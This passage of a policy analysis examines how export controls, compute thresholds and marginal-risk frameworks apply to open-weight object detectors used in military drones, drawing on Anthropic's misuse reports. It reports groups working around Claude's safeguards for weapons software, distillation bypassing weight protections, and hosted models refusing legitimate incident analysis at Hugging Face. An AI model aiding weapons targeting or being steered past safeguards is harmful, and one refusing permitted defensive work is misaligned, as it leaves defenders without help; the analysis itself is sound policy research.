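| Reduced ability | The publisher releases a weaker version | Fine-tuning may restore what is missing |
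| Screening of papers and code | Experts check risky work before publication | Authors can publish somewhere else |
| Licences with penalties | The publisher cuts off updates, sues or blacklists a user who breaks the terms | The copy keeps working without updates |

Vetted access already works fairly well for companies that make DNA to order. Customers have to identify themselves, and the company can check every order because it makes every piece of DNA. A detector's publisher can check only the first download, because anyone who has the weights can copy them and pass them on.

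The proposals are more promising for work that nobody else has published. Righetti and Boulanin note that a theoretical paper takes more effort to misuse than a finished, well-documented program. A laboratory with a new method for coordinating groups of drones could publish the theory and share the code only with people it trusts. That could delay users who lack the skill to write the code themselves. Withholding code would do little to delay misuse of object detection, because free, well-documented programs have been available for years.

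Agreeing on what to restrict will also be difficult. Boston Dynamics and several other robot makers have called for rules against arming general-purpose robots, but Righetti and Boulanin describe such efforts as very narrow. They concede that voluntary red lines may be too weak a legal basis for holding violators accountable. However, companies and laboratories in different countries can adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

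### Why existing copies matter

No publisher can recall a model that other people have downloaded. New restrictions would apply only to future models, and existing ones may be good enough to find common kinds of vehicle.

Armed forces value open weights partly for this permanence. CSIS argued in 2024 that the Pentagon could run open models on its own computers and hire competing companies to retrain them, while a closed model would tie it to one supplier. CSIS compared this with the US Army's purchase of a new long-range aircraft. The army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because it did not fully comply with the army's open-design rules. The winning company gave the army full access to the technical data needed for maintenance.

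The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made the argument more pressing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, March 2026) argues that a government with its own copy of the weights doesn't depend on a supplier's policies or finances, and that the supplier can't take the model away. Grogan makes this case for the American government, but it applies equally to Russia's.

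## Export controls on vision software and model weights

Neither a government nor a publisher can recall a detector once it has been downloaded, but a government can make it illegal to export software without permission. The United States restricted one kind of vision software this way in 2020. It later wrote a similar control for the weights of very large AI models, then withdrew it. Both controls left out small detectors that anyone could download.

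### The 2020 rule on geospatial software

On 6 January 2020, the US Commerce Department began requiring export licences for some programs that train neural networks to find objects in geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, set out the rule in *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) and classified these programs as 0D521.

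A program needed this licence only if it was "specially designed" for the job and met four conditions together. Suppose a city planner wants to count swimming pools in satellite pictures:

| Condition | In the planner's work | Does an ordinary trained detector meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A graphical interface lets the user mark objects and extract positive and negative samples | The planner clicks on pools, and on ponds and blue roofs that aren't pools | No |
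| The program evens out the scale, colour and rotation of the positive samples | It resizes the marked pools and turns them all the same way | No |
| It trains a deep convolutional neural network on the samples | The network learns to tell pools from other things | No, because its training is already over |
| It finds objects with the trained network by matching their rotational pattern | It finds pools in new pictures, whichever way they lie | Only partly: it finds objects, but usually by another method |

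The rule did not cover programs that ran on typed commands without a graphical interface. The general software that people use to train YOLO models probably would not have counted as "specially designed" either, because farmers and factories use it for all kinds of images. The entry covers geospatial imagery and point clouds, a kind of three-dimensional map data. It defines point clouds but not geospatial imagery, so it is unclear whether live video from a drone would have counted.

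The conditions are so specific that they seem to describe one company's product. The bureau named no company, but its list allows an entry to identify an item by model number.

Berkeley Lab's staff notice *Issuance of Export Control Regulations* explains that the rule covered only the software itself, not the know-how needed to develop it or products that used it. On that reading, a company could have trained a detector with a controlled program in the United States and exported the detector without a licence under this rule.

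The licence requirement applied to every country except Canada, so it covered a mapping firm in Britain as well as one in China. The only exception was for certain exports by or to US government agencies. Officials decided each application separately. Under *Regional stability*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the test is whether an export could add to a country's military capabilities in a way that upsets a region's military balance.

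### Whether the rule is still in force

The rule was temporary from the start. The bureau uses classifications like 0D521 to control an item while the government decides how to classify it permanently. These controls last one year, and the bureau can extend them twice, by a year each time, if the United States has proposed the same control to the relevant international group. Extending a control beyond three years requires a formal decision by a senior Commerce official, which the bureau must publish.

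The member countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Their agreement mattered because a control that only one country applies mainly restricts that country's own companies, while foreign developers can still sell similar software.

The United States submitted its proposal in 2020, but the group did not formally meet that year because of the pandemic. The bureau extended the control in *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). The group's limited meetings in 2021 left too little time to discuss the proposal, so the bureau extended the control again, until 6 January 2023, in *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022).

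The control on 0D521 software almost certainly lapsed on 6 January 2023, although its text is still in the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the table of holding controls, lists that as the date the software loses its special classification unless the bureau renews or reclassifies it. The table's record of amendments ends in January 2022. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* showed the same entry and the same record on 12 August 2026.

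Another entry supports this conclusion. The table still lists an epoxy that hides electronic parts from X-ray microscopes, though that entry's expiry date was in November 2016, so the table evidently keeps entries long after their dates have passed. The bureau could have moved the geospatial software to a permanent category instead, but then it would normally have changed the table.

When a holding control expires, the item becomes "EAR99", the label for anything that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover but don't list. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most customers without a licence, but they still need one for some buyers, uses and countries. An American company would therefore still need a licence to sell an unpublished program of this kind to a Russian arms maker.

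### Why published software is outside the rules

Those remaining limits don't apply to published software. According to eCFR's *Published*, unclassified software and technology are outside the regulations once they are available to the public "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. The exclusion also applied to 0D521, so a program that met all four conditions needed no licence if its developer had made it public.

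Open-weight detectors fit this description well because anyone can download the pretrained YOLO weights, and both permissive and copyleft licences let users pass on copies. The exclusion covers both software and technology, so it does not matter which category weights fall into.

If a publisher approves each user and forbids them to share the file, the file may not count as published, and the export rules would then apply to it. A publisher who vets users could therefore face more legal duties than one who posts the file openly. These extra duties would be light for most detectors, which would probably be classified as EAR99, but they could still discourage vetting.

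The government has made two exceptions to the exclusion. The rules still cover some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make certain guns. A file for a gun part has one obvious use, so a regulator can control it without affecting many other people. An exception for detectors that recognise vehicles would also affect traffic planners, insurers and rescue teams.

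Such an exception would also have little effect on foreign developers. Researchers in China and Taiwan released several of the main YOLO versions, and they don't need an American licence to post a model they developed there.

### The control on model weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule mostly concerned advanced chips, but it also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "certain advanced closed-weight" models. The main threshold was 10^26 operations in training, the same number as in the 2023 executive order.

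Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary by a trade law firm, sets out who was exempt:

- Open-weight models were exempt, whatever their size.
- Closed models were exempt if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training had passed 10^26 operations.
- Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception to export controlled weights, except to countries under an arms embargo.

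The exemption for weaker closed models is sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. But it meant the control would cover fewer models whenever a developer anywhere released a stronger open model, so a Chinese company could have freed an American model from the licence requirement by publishing a better one.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It then left the text in place for 18 months. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026 and that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. In June, the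 online regulations still required a licence to send weights classified as 4E091 anywhere in the world.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and notes that the rule was never enforced. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the classification for model weights has been removed. The bureau is taking comments on the new rule until January 2027.

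The government can still restrict a particular company's models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

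For those 18 days, an export control on a model worked almost perfectly, though crudely, since it cut off American hospitals as well as foreign armies. It worked because Anthropic hosted the models and could switch them off. The same letter to a detector's publisher would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

### Why a compute threshold misses small detectors

A threshold based on training compute is a rough measure of general ability, since developers usually use more computation to make a model better at many tasks. It is a poor measure of narrow abilities, because a model can learn some of them, such as finding vehicles in a picture, with very little computation. Larger detectors are also sometimes barely better than smaller ones at an easy task, as the fish study found.

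The computation needed to train a detector is roughly:

Operations = 3 × operations per image × number of images × passes through the images

Training YOLO26s from random weights takes much more computation than fine-tuning it. COCO has about 118,000 training images, so 500 passes through them would take 3 × 20.9 billion × 118,000 × 500, or about 4 × 10^18, operations.

For a language model, a common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a Jetson, learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

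| Training | Operations | How far below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning YOLO26s on fish | 2 × 10^16 | 5 billion times |
| Training YOLO26s from random weights | 4 × 10^18 | About 27 million times |
| Training Llama 3.1 8B | 7 × 10^23 | About 140 times |

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A threshold of 10^22 operations would cover Llama 3.1 8B and many other modest language models, but it would still be thousands of times too high to cover the detector. A threshold low enough to cover the detector would also cover models that count cattle or read X-rays. A single chip performing 100 trillion operations per second could finish the detector's training in about ten hours, so regulators would have to monitor almost everyone who rents a graphics processor for a day.

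The November 2026 rule also relies on scale, although it controls access to computing power instead of weights. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance":

Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

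With 16-bit numbers, 12 million units equal 750,000 trillion operations per second. At that speed, training the detector from random weights would take about five seconds. The bureau wants to keep these companies from training advanced models that could help them develop weapons, and the limit may suit that purpose. But a drone maker that needs only a small detector could train it at speeds thousands of times below the limit.

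The bureau has tried to define controlled AI by function and by size. The functional description in 0D521 was too narrow to cover ordinary detectors, and a broader one would have covered a lot of civilian software. Defining controlled AI by size avoids that problem only because it excludes small models.

### What arms lists cover

Governments also keep lists of military goods, which cover some targeting software. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says its regulations exclude items that only the State Department controls under its arms rules. Category XII of the State Department's list covers fire control (the equipment and software used to aim a weapon), lasers, imaging and guidance equipment, and directly related software. The Commerce list refers exporters to Category XII for laser aiming systems and some night-vision sights.

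The Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list similarly covers fire-control equipment, and equipment for acquiring, tracking or recognising targets, if it is specially designed for military use. The list also covers software specially designed or modified to make ordinary equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment. A detector fine-tuned to steer an attack drone could well be covered, even if it began as a free model for counting cars.

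Arms lists classify software by what the developer designed or modified it to do, which a detector's output can't show. They can stop an arms company from selling its finished targeting software abroad without permission, but they don't stop a foreign company from downloading the civilian model and adapting it for targeting itself. When an army uses software developed in its own country, there may be no export to license.

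### Chips and cameras

Governments have had somewhat more success controlling physical parts. CSIS counted 705 AI-relevant components recovered from Russian systems, and Nvidia's Jetson modules still reach Russia through resale despite sanctions. The count is evidence that parts get past the controls, but it doesn't measure how many others were kept out or how much more Russia paid for the ones it got.

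Physical parts, however, leave evidence. Investigators can read the markings on a recovered module, find out when it was made and ask the manufacturer who bought it. Customs officers can seize a shipment, and a government can press a distributor whose modules keep turning up in wreckage.

Regulators can also base rules on measurable properties. American controls on thermal cameras depend partly on frame rate, and one important category excludes cameras limited to nine frames per second. At that rate, a drone moving at 20 metres per second travels more than 2 metres between frames, which makes it harder to follow a moving object.

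The same category exempts certain cameras built for passenger cars if they contain a mechanism that disables them when someone removes them from the car. Researchers have tried to build comparable limits into published weights, but further training has weakened or removed those limits.

The biggest difference is that an army needs a new computer for every drone but has to obtain the detector only once. To build 10,000 drones with onboard detectors, it has to obtain 10,000 small computers, and each shipment gives customs officers a chance to seize some. If they seize a third, the army may have to build a third fewer of these drones or pay for replacements. Blocking 99 out of 100 attempts to download the detector would still leave the army with one file it could copy onto all 10,000 drones.

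## How to measure the risk a frontier model adds

A group with a free detector might still want a frontier model's help with another part of its project, such as writing or testing software. If the model refuses, the group may get similar help from an engineer, a textbook or an open-weight model. Marginal risk takes these alternatives into account:

Marginal risk = expected harm with the model available − expected harm with the best alternatives

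Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made comparing expected harm with and without a model standard in the debate about open weights. An earlier policy brief had already urged this approach, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, presents evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could reduce it, and states the assumptions. Of seven published analyses of misuse, on subjects from phone scams to biological weapons, six did not complete all the steps. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown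 that open models increased it.

The method doesn't always favour open release. The researchers judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers already had tools for this. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images, because fine-tuned open models let people without special skills make such images of a particular person.

Governments quickly took up the idea of marginal risk. In its main report on open models, the Biden administration advised against restricting weights, but found it too difficult to conclude whether the models posed "more marginal risks than benefits", as CSIS reported in 2024. A draft from NIST, the US standards agency, also calls for attention to marginal risk, as Commey notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

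Researchers can sometimes measure marginal risk directly by giving the same task to teams with and without a model. CSIS cites exercises on biological weapons in which the two groups performed similarly. Those exercises used models now more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about current models.

### An invented example

Suppose 100 groups each start a project that will cause harm if it succeeds. All the numbers here are invented:

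| Help available | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|
| Free components only | 60 |
| Free components and an open-weight assistant | 64 |
| Free components and a frontier model | 66 |

Without an open-weight assistant, the frontier model adds six successes, so its refusals can prevent at most six. The other 60 projects succeed whatever the model does. With an open-weight assistant, four of those six projects would succeed anyway, so refusals can prevent at most two. A frontier model that refuses half the groups that depend on it would prevent one success.

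The six successes measure what a frontier model adds to free components, while the two measure what its developer can still prevent. A developer that reported only the six would exaggerate the value of its refusals.

### Different actors, different alternatives

Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to specify who the malicious actors are and what resources they have, because a lone hacker and a state agency work differently. The same applies to drone projects. The next table uses invented numbers again, out of 100 projects by each kind of actor:

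| Actor | Main alternatives | Likely bottleneck | Free components only | With open-weight assistant | With frontier model | Refusals prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State programme | Its own engineers, suppliers and models | Mass production and supplies | 95 | 97 | 97 | 0 |
| Small armed group | Free software and a few skilled members | Making the parts work together | 60 | 64 | 66 | 2 |
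| Lone individual | Free software and online guides | Skill, money and a place to test | 5 | 8 | 11 | 3 |

In this example, the lone individual gains the most from a frontier model's help but still usually fails, because the model can explain a task but doesn't supply money or parts. A state gains almost nothing from the model's advice because it can hire people who already know the answer.

A one-point rise in the success rate can also mean very different amounts of harm, depending on whose project it is. One successful state programme might produce thousands of drones, so a small rise in its chance of success could add more harm than a larger rise for individuals. An analyst has to multiply each group's change in success rate by its number of projects and the harm per success.

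### The rising baseline

Each new open-weight model improves the alternatives, which raises the baseline for the next comparison. Suppose that 64 projects succeed at first with the best open model, that a new frontier model adds two successes each year, and that open models catch up before the following year. Reviewers would correctly report a marginal risk of two every year, while the number of successful projects would rise from 64 to 74 over five years.

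A developer deciding whether its model should refuse a request today needs the annual figure, because it can't undo earlier releases. A government that wants to know whether such projects are getting easier needs a comparison with a fixed date. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows for other baselines like this, including hypothetical ones.

Open releases need particular care because each developer can point to the last release and say its own adds little risk. An open release also makes other models' refusals less useful, as the open-weight assistant did in the invented example.

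### Delay, speed and scale

Refusals can be worthwhile even if an open model will offer the same help later. Suppose 100 projects start every year, frontier help would add six successes a year, and an open model catches up after four months:

Successes avoided during the delay = 6 per year × 4/12 of a year = 2

Some of these groups may try again once the open model arrives, which would delay the harm rather than reduce it. But a later attack may meet better defences if the defenders have used the time to prepare.

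A model can also add risk without changing the success rate. If 60 in 100 projects succeed with or without a frontier model, but its help shortens each one from twelve months to four, teams that start again as soon as they finish will complete three times as many a year. A test that records only success or failure would put the marginal risk at zero. Measuring expected harm over a fixed period avoids this mistake. It also captures increases in scale, such as the same team managing ten devices instead of one.

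### How far open weights trail the frontier

The length of the delay depends partly on how quickly open models catch up. Researchers usually take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does this with a general index of ability, and the research group Epoch AI uses its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Two other estimates cover only cyber skills: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Barry. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also reports a test of visual and spatial reasoning based on 60 photographs of furniture assembly.

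| Ability | Source | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Overall | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of task | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

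The lag changes from week to week. When the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December, no better open-weight model had appeared, so Raschka put the lag at 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on the test. An undated analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. The lag can also vary by task for a single model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 on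 cyber tasks.

There is no clear trend across these estimates. AISI measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and its later estimate was shorter. Epoch AI's overall average rose slightly between October 2025, when it was about three months, and May 2026.

None of the tests measures help with a drone project, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. For object detection on a small computer, there may be no lag, because the leading fast detectors are open-weight.

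A group may also have to wait longer than the lag, since the best open models are too large for most people's computers. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres, to run the earlier Kimi K3, according to Commey. People can rent such hardware or use a company that hosts the model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If the same pattern holds for the help they need, refusals might delay a well-funded group by a few months and somebody with one home computer by up to a year.

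### Who waits when a developer withholds weights

Commey's 2026 paper treats withholding as a delay that affects some people more than others. A laboratory has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it chooses among four policies:

- It keeps control of access, for instance by hosting the model.
- It gives selected defenders early access, then publishes the weights.
- It publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
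- It publishes them with minimal restrictions.

The model has three groups of users. If the laboratory withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, might steal the model, distil it or use a foreign one. Defenders are numerous and scattered, and many have fewer such options. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is easy to get.

Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. If the model has usefulness q to a group, then:

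Chance of having a substitute after t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

Expected capability that immediate release adds at that point = q × e^(−λt)

The table uses Commey's illustrative rates and sets q to 1 for everyone:

| Group | Rate λ | Average wait | Capability that release adds after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
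| Opportunistic adversaries | Close to 0 | Very long | Almost 1 |

At these rates, withholding the model delays defenders about four and a half months longer than it delays the sophisticated adversaries it is meant to stop. Releasing the model helps defenders more than those adversaries, but it helps opportunists most. This ranking can change if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

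Early access for defenders helps only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years:

Chance of a head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)), where λ is the adversaries' rate

If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λ = 4), a one-year window works only 11 percent of the time, and an endless one would not do much better. With Commey's main values, where defenders need about five months, a one-year window works about 70 percent of the time.

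To compare the policies overall, Commey combines the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and a one-time penalty for releasing something nobody can recall. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 7.7 percent of combinations when Commey narrowed the range and in 32.3 percent when it was wider. Because none of the values comes from data, Commey's model is more useful for identifying what a developer should measure than for choosing a policy.

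Two assumptions limit its use here. The first is that each group finds its substitute independently of the others, whereas a strong new open model reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day. The second is that defenders benefit directly from access to the model. This makes sense for software, where they can use the model to find and fix flaws, but protection against drones depends more on equipment such as jammers and interceptors. Publishing a model would probably help those defenders less, which favours withholding more than the main results suggest.

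Refusals can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The company tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. The company then finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This is one incident, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen, but they belong in the calculation along with the harm that refusals prevent.

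### The military uses that this approach neglects

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the debate over what models might add to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from how armies already use AI. They are concerned about intelligence, surveillance and target selection, where mistakes kill civilians now. They cite Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which helped select targets in Gaza. Those systems are not foundation models (large general-purpose models), as they acknowledge, and several of their examples of foundation models in targeting were proposals or sales pitches. The evidence is stronger now that Claude has reportedly been used to identify and prioritise targets in Iran.

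The criticism shows a gap in the usual definition of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues count intentional misuse, but an army that uses a model under contract isn't misusing it in the ordinary sense. If the model mistakenly identifies a school as a target and an officer approves the strike, the deaths may not count under this definition.

Widening the definition to include authorised use would help, but a model that contributed to deaths can still have a marginal risk of zero. If a rival's model would have suggested the same school, withdrawing the first model would have changed nothing, so its marginal risk for that strike is zero. This does not show that the military's use of such models is safe, or that the supplier has no responsibility for it.

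Khlaaf and colleagues also call the case for withholding weights unsubstantiated. They argue that an adversary can distil a hosted model, and that withholding weights does nothing about narrow models built for military tasks. The point about narrow models applies well to small detectors. But they go too far in calling arguments about publishing weights "futile", because distillation takes time and money, may produce a weaker model, and gives the provider a chance to notice.

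Khlaaf and colleagues mainly propose controlling data instead, by removing personal information from training data and keeping military systems separate from commercial models. Commercial models learn from large amounts of personal information, which could help an army identify and track people. These measures could make a general-purpose model less useful for compiling lists of people to attack, but they would do little about a detector that finds trucks, which needs no personal information.

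## What a frontier model could add

A frontier model can affect what a drone can do without running on it. Engineers can use one to write the drone's software or to label the pictures that train its detector. An army can run one on a server to help choose targets. In each case, the risk the frontier model adds depends on how well people could do the same work with free models and ordinary skills.

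### Writing and joining software

A drone needs code that connects its camera, detector, tracking software and autopilot. Many of the parts are free, but somebody has to make them work together.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a test of how much a frontier model helps with this kind of work on a civilian robot. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with its own software, and finally without anyone steering. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet.

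The Claude team finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the Claude team took about half the time. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot's camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The other team believed some wrong advice online, gave up on the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. Once it had connected, the other team wrote its control program faster than the Claude team, which produced about nine times as much code and spent some time on side projects. Neither team's robot could retrieve the ball by itself.

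A contest between two teams gives only a rough idea of the effect. The participants used Claude every day at work, so the team without it had lost a familiar tool, which probably widened the gap.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

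| | Time for the four tasks that both teams finished | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 picked an outdated object detector but got it to work. Like the human teams, it couldn't control the robot well enough to bring the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to program the robot to do this.

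Neither trial included an open-weight model, so the results show what Claude adds to free software and the internet, but not what it adds to a free assistant. The gain over a free assistant is the one that refusals could still prevent.

Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, a trial with a flying drone, has the same limitation. It tested 15 hosted models from three developers on a benchmark built by Andon Labs, in which the models wrote software for a drone to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs split the job into five tasks and wrote a reference solution for each with the help of coding agents. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched the reference on four tasks in at least one of ten runs, but its average result matched the reference on only three. It did worst at turning video into a map of the office. In a test with the real drone, its software mistook a wall for a doorway and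 steered the drone into it.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Each model wrote flight software for a simulated drone, then tested and revised it over a fixed number of flights. In one group of tests, the software had to steer the drone to a vehicle marked in the first picture. Software by Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 20 percent of 540 launches, and software by Kimi K3 in 1.6 percent. In the easiest setting, the rates were 80 and 15 percent. Both models could write software that followed a route with a good GPS signal, but Kimi K3's failed badly when the signal was jammed or false.

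This is the largest gap between frontier and open-weight models in the evidence on drones, but it may overstate what refusals can prevent. The models had no internet access, and none used a trained detector or ready-made tracking software, which real developers can get for free. A person working with Kimi K3 could also correct some of its mistakes. Anthropic calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling" and notes that it didn't measure how much the models help people. Success in a simulation also doesn't show that the software would work on a real drone.

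Further evidence comes from six attempts to use Claude for weapons, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four concerned software for weapons or targeting, and the other two purchasing and intelligence gathering.

In one case, a small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write and test software for a group of attack drones. The drones were supposed to choose their own targets, including people, without human approval. Claude would not have run on the drones. The team trained its own vision model on Ukrainian combat footage and planned to use a small language model to decide when to attack, observe or return. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. A model's refusal to help can affect this kind of project while the engineers are still writing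 the code, but not once the drone is finished.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the requests from the group in Yemen, which was working on guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. A consultant in Mali had also used Claude to build a surveillance system, which kept working after a ban because it ran on local models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

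The people in the cases Anthropic reported used Claude although open-weight models were available, and several worked to get around Anthropic's controls, so they evidently thought Claude was worth the effort. But the groups writing weapons software already had expertise and hardware, so they might have succeeded without Claude, only more slowly. Anthropic is the only source for these cases, and outsiders can't check its accounts.

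Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that the models wouldn't have been as good at improving a drone's software a year earlier, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

### Labels, generated pictures and distillation

A frontier model could also label pictures for training a detector. The work this saves depends on the size of the collection:

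Labelling time = pictures × boxes per picture × seconds per box

Suppose a farmer has 1,000 drone photographs with five cows in each and takes 10 seconds to draw a box around a cow. Labelling them all would take about 14 hours. At the same rate, labelling 5 million frames, the size of Ukraine's collection, would take about 69,000 hours, or 35 years of full-time work.

For a small detector, a frontier model saves at most a couple of days. A free open-vocabulary detector can draw many of the first boxes, though it may miss a lot in aerial images. The saving is much larger for millions of frames, but an organisation with that many can usually afford to run an open-weight model on its own servers, and Ukraine's frames are already labelled.

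Developers can also train detectors on generated pictures. In the Utah test described earlier, doing so raised a car detector's score by about 12 points. Open-weight image generators and ordinary 3D graphics software can produce such pictures, so a refusal from a hosted model would probably make little difference.

Distillation can transfer more general abilities than labelling. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that it also bypasses protections on model weights, because someone copying a hosted model needs only its answers.

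A frontier model's capabilities may therefore reach a drone through another company's open-weight model. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. It says Alibaba was behind more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The smallest Qwen3.5 model runs on Jetson computers, though it is unclear whether that version was trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic makes similar accusations about the Kimi and GLM models. Beijing has rejected related American claims, according to The Next Web.

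If Anthropic is right, some of the ability of today's free substitutes came from hosted models. Claude's refusals are not necessarily copied along with its abilities, because whoever does the copying can leave them out of the training examples. Account monitoring might therefore slow the spread of these abilities more than refusals would, since the individual requests can be about ordinary mathematics or programming.

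The military evidence is weaker. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. In one, a team that included members of a Chinese military unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarised computer code almost as well. In another, engineers at a state-owned company shrank large security models to run on processors inside street cameras. The cameras are more comparable to a drone, but this work seems to have started from Chinese models.

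None of these examples is a detector for a drone. The papers appeared one to two years after the experiments, so current practice may be well ahead of them. Three of Cheung's endnotes seem to have been swapped, which makes the individual claims harder to check.

### Adapting to new conditions

A detector that worked in summer may fail in snow, and an enemy may change its camouflage or jamming. So an army that can update its software faster has an advantage, and a frontier model could speed up parts of that work.

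Suppose the farmer's cattle detector needs an update for winter. Filming takes two days, labelling two, changing the code two and test flights three. Training takes less than an hour. If a frontier model makes the labelling and coding 20 times faster:

New time = work the model can't speed up + work it can speed up ÷ speed-up

New time = 5 + 4 ÷ 20 = 5.2 days

In this invented example, the frontier model cuts the update from nine days to 5.2. An open-weight model half as fast, with a speed-up of 10, would take 5.4 days, about five hours longer. The frontier model's advantage would be greater if the open-weight model couldn't do the work at all.

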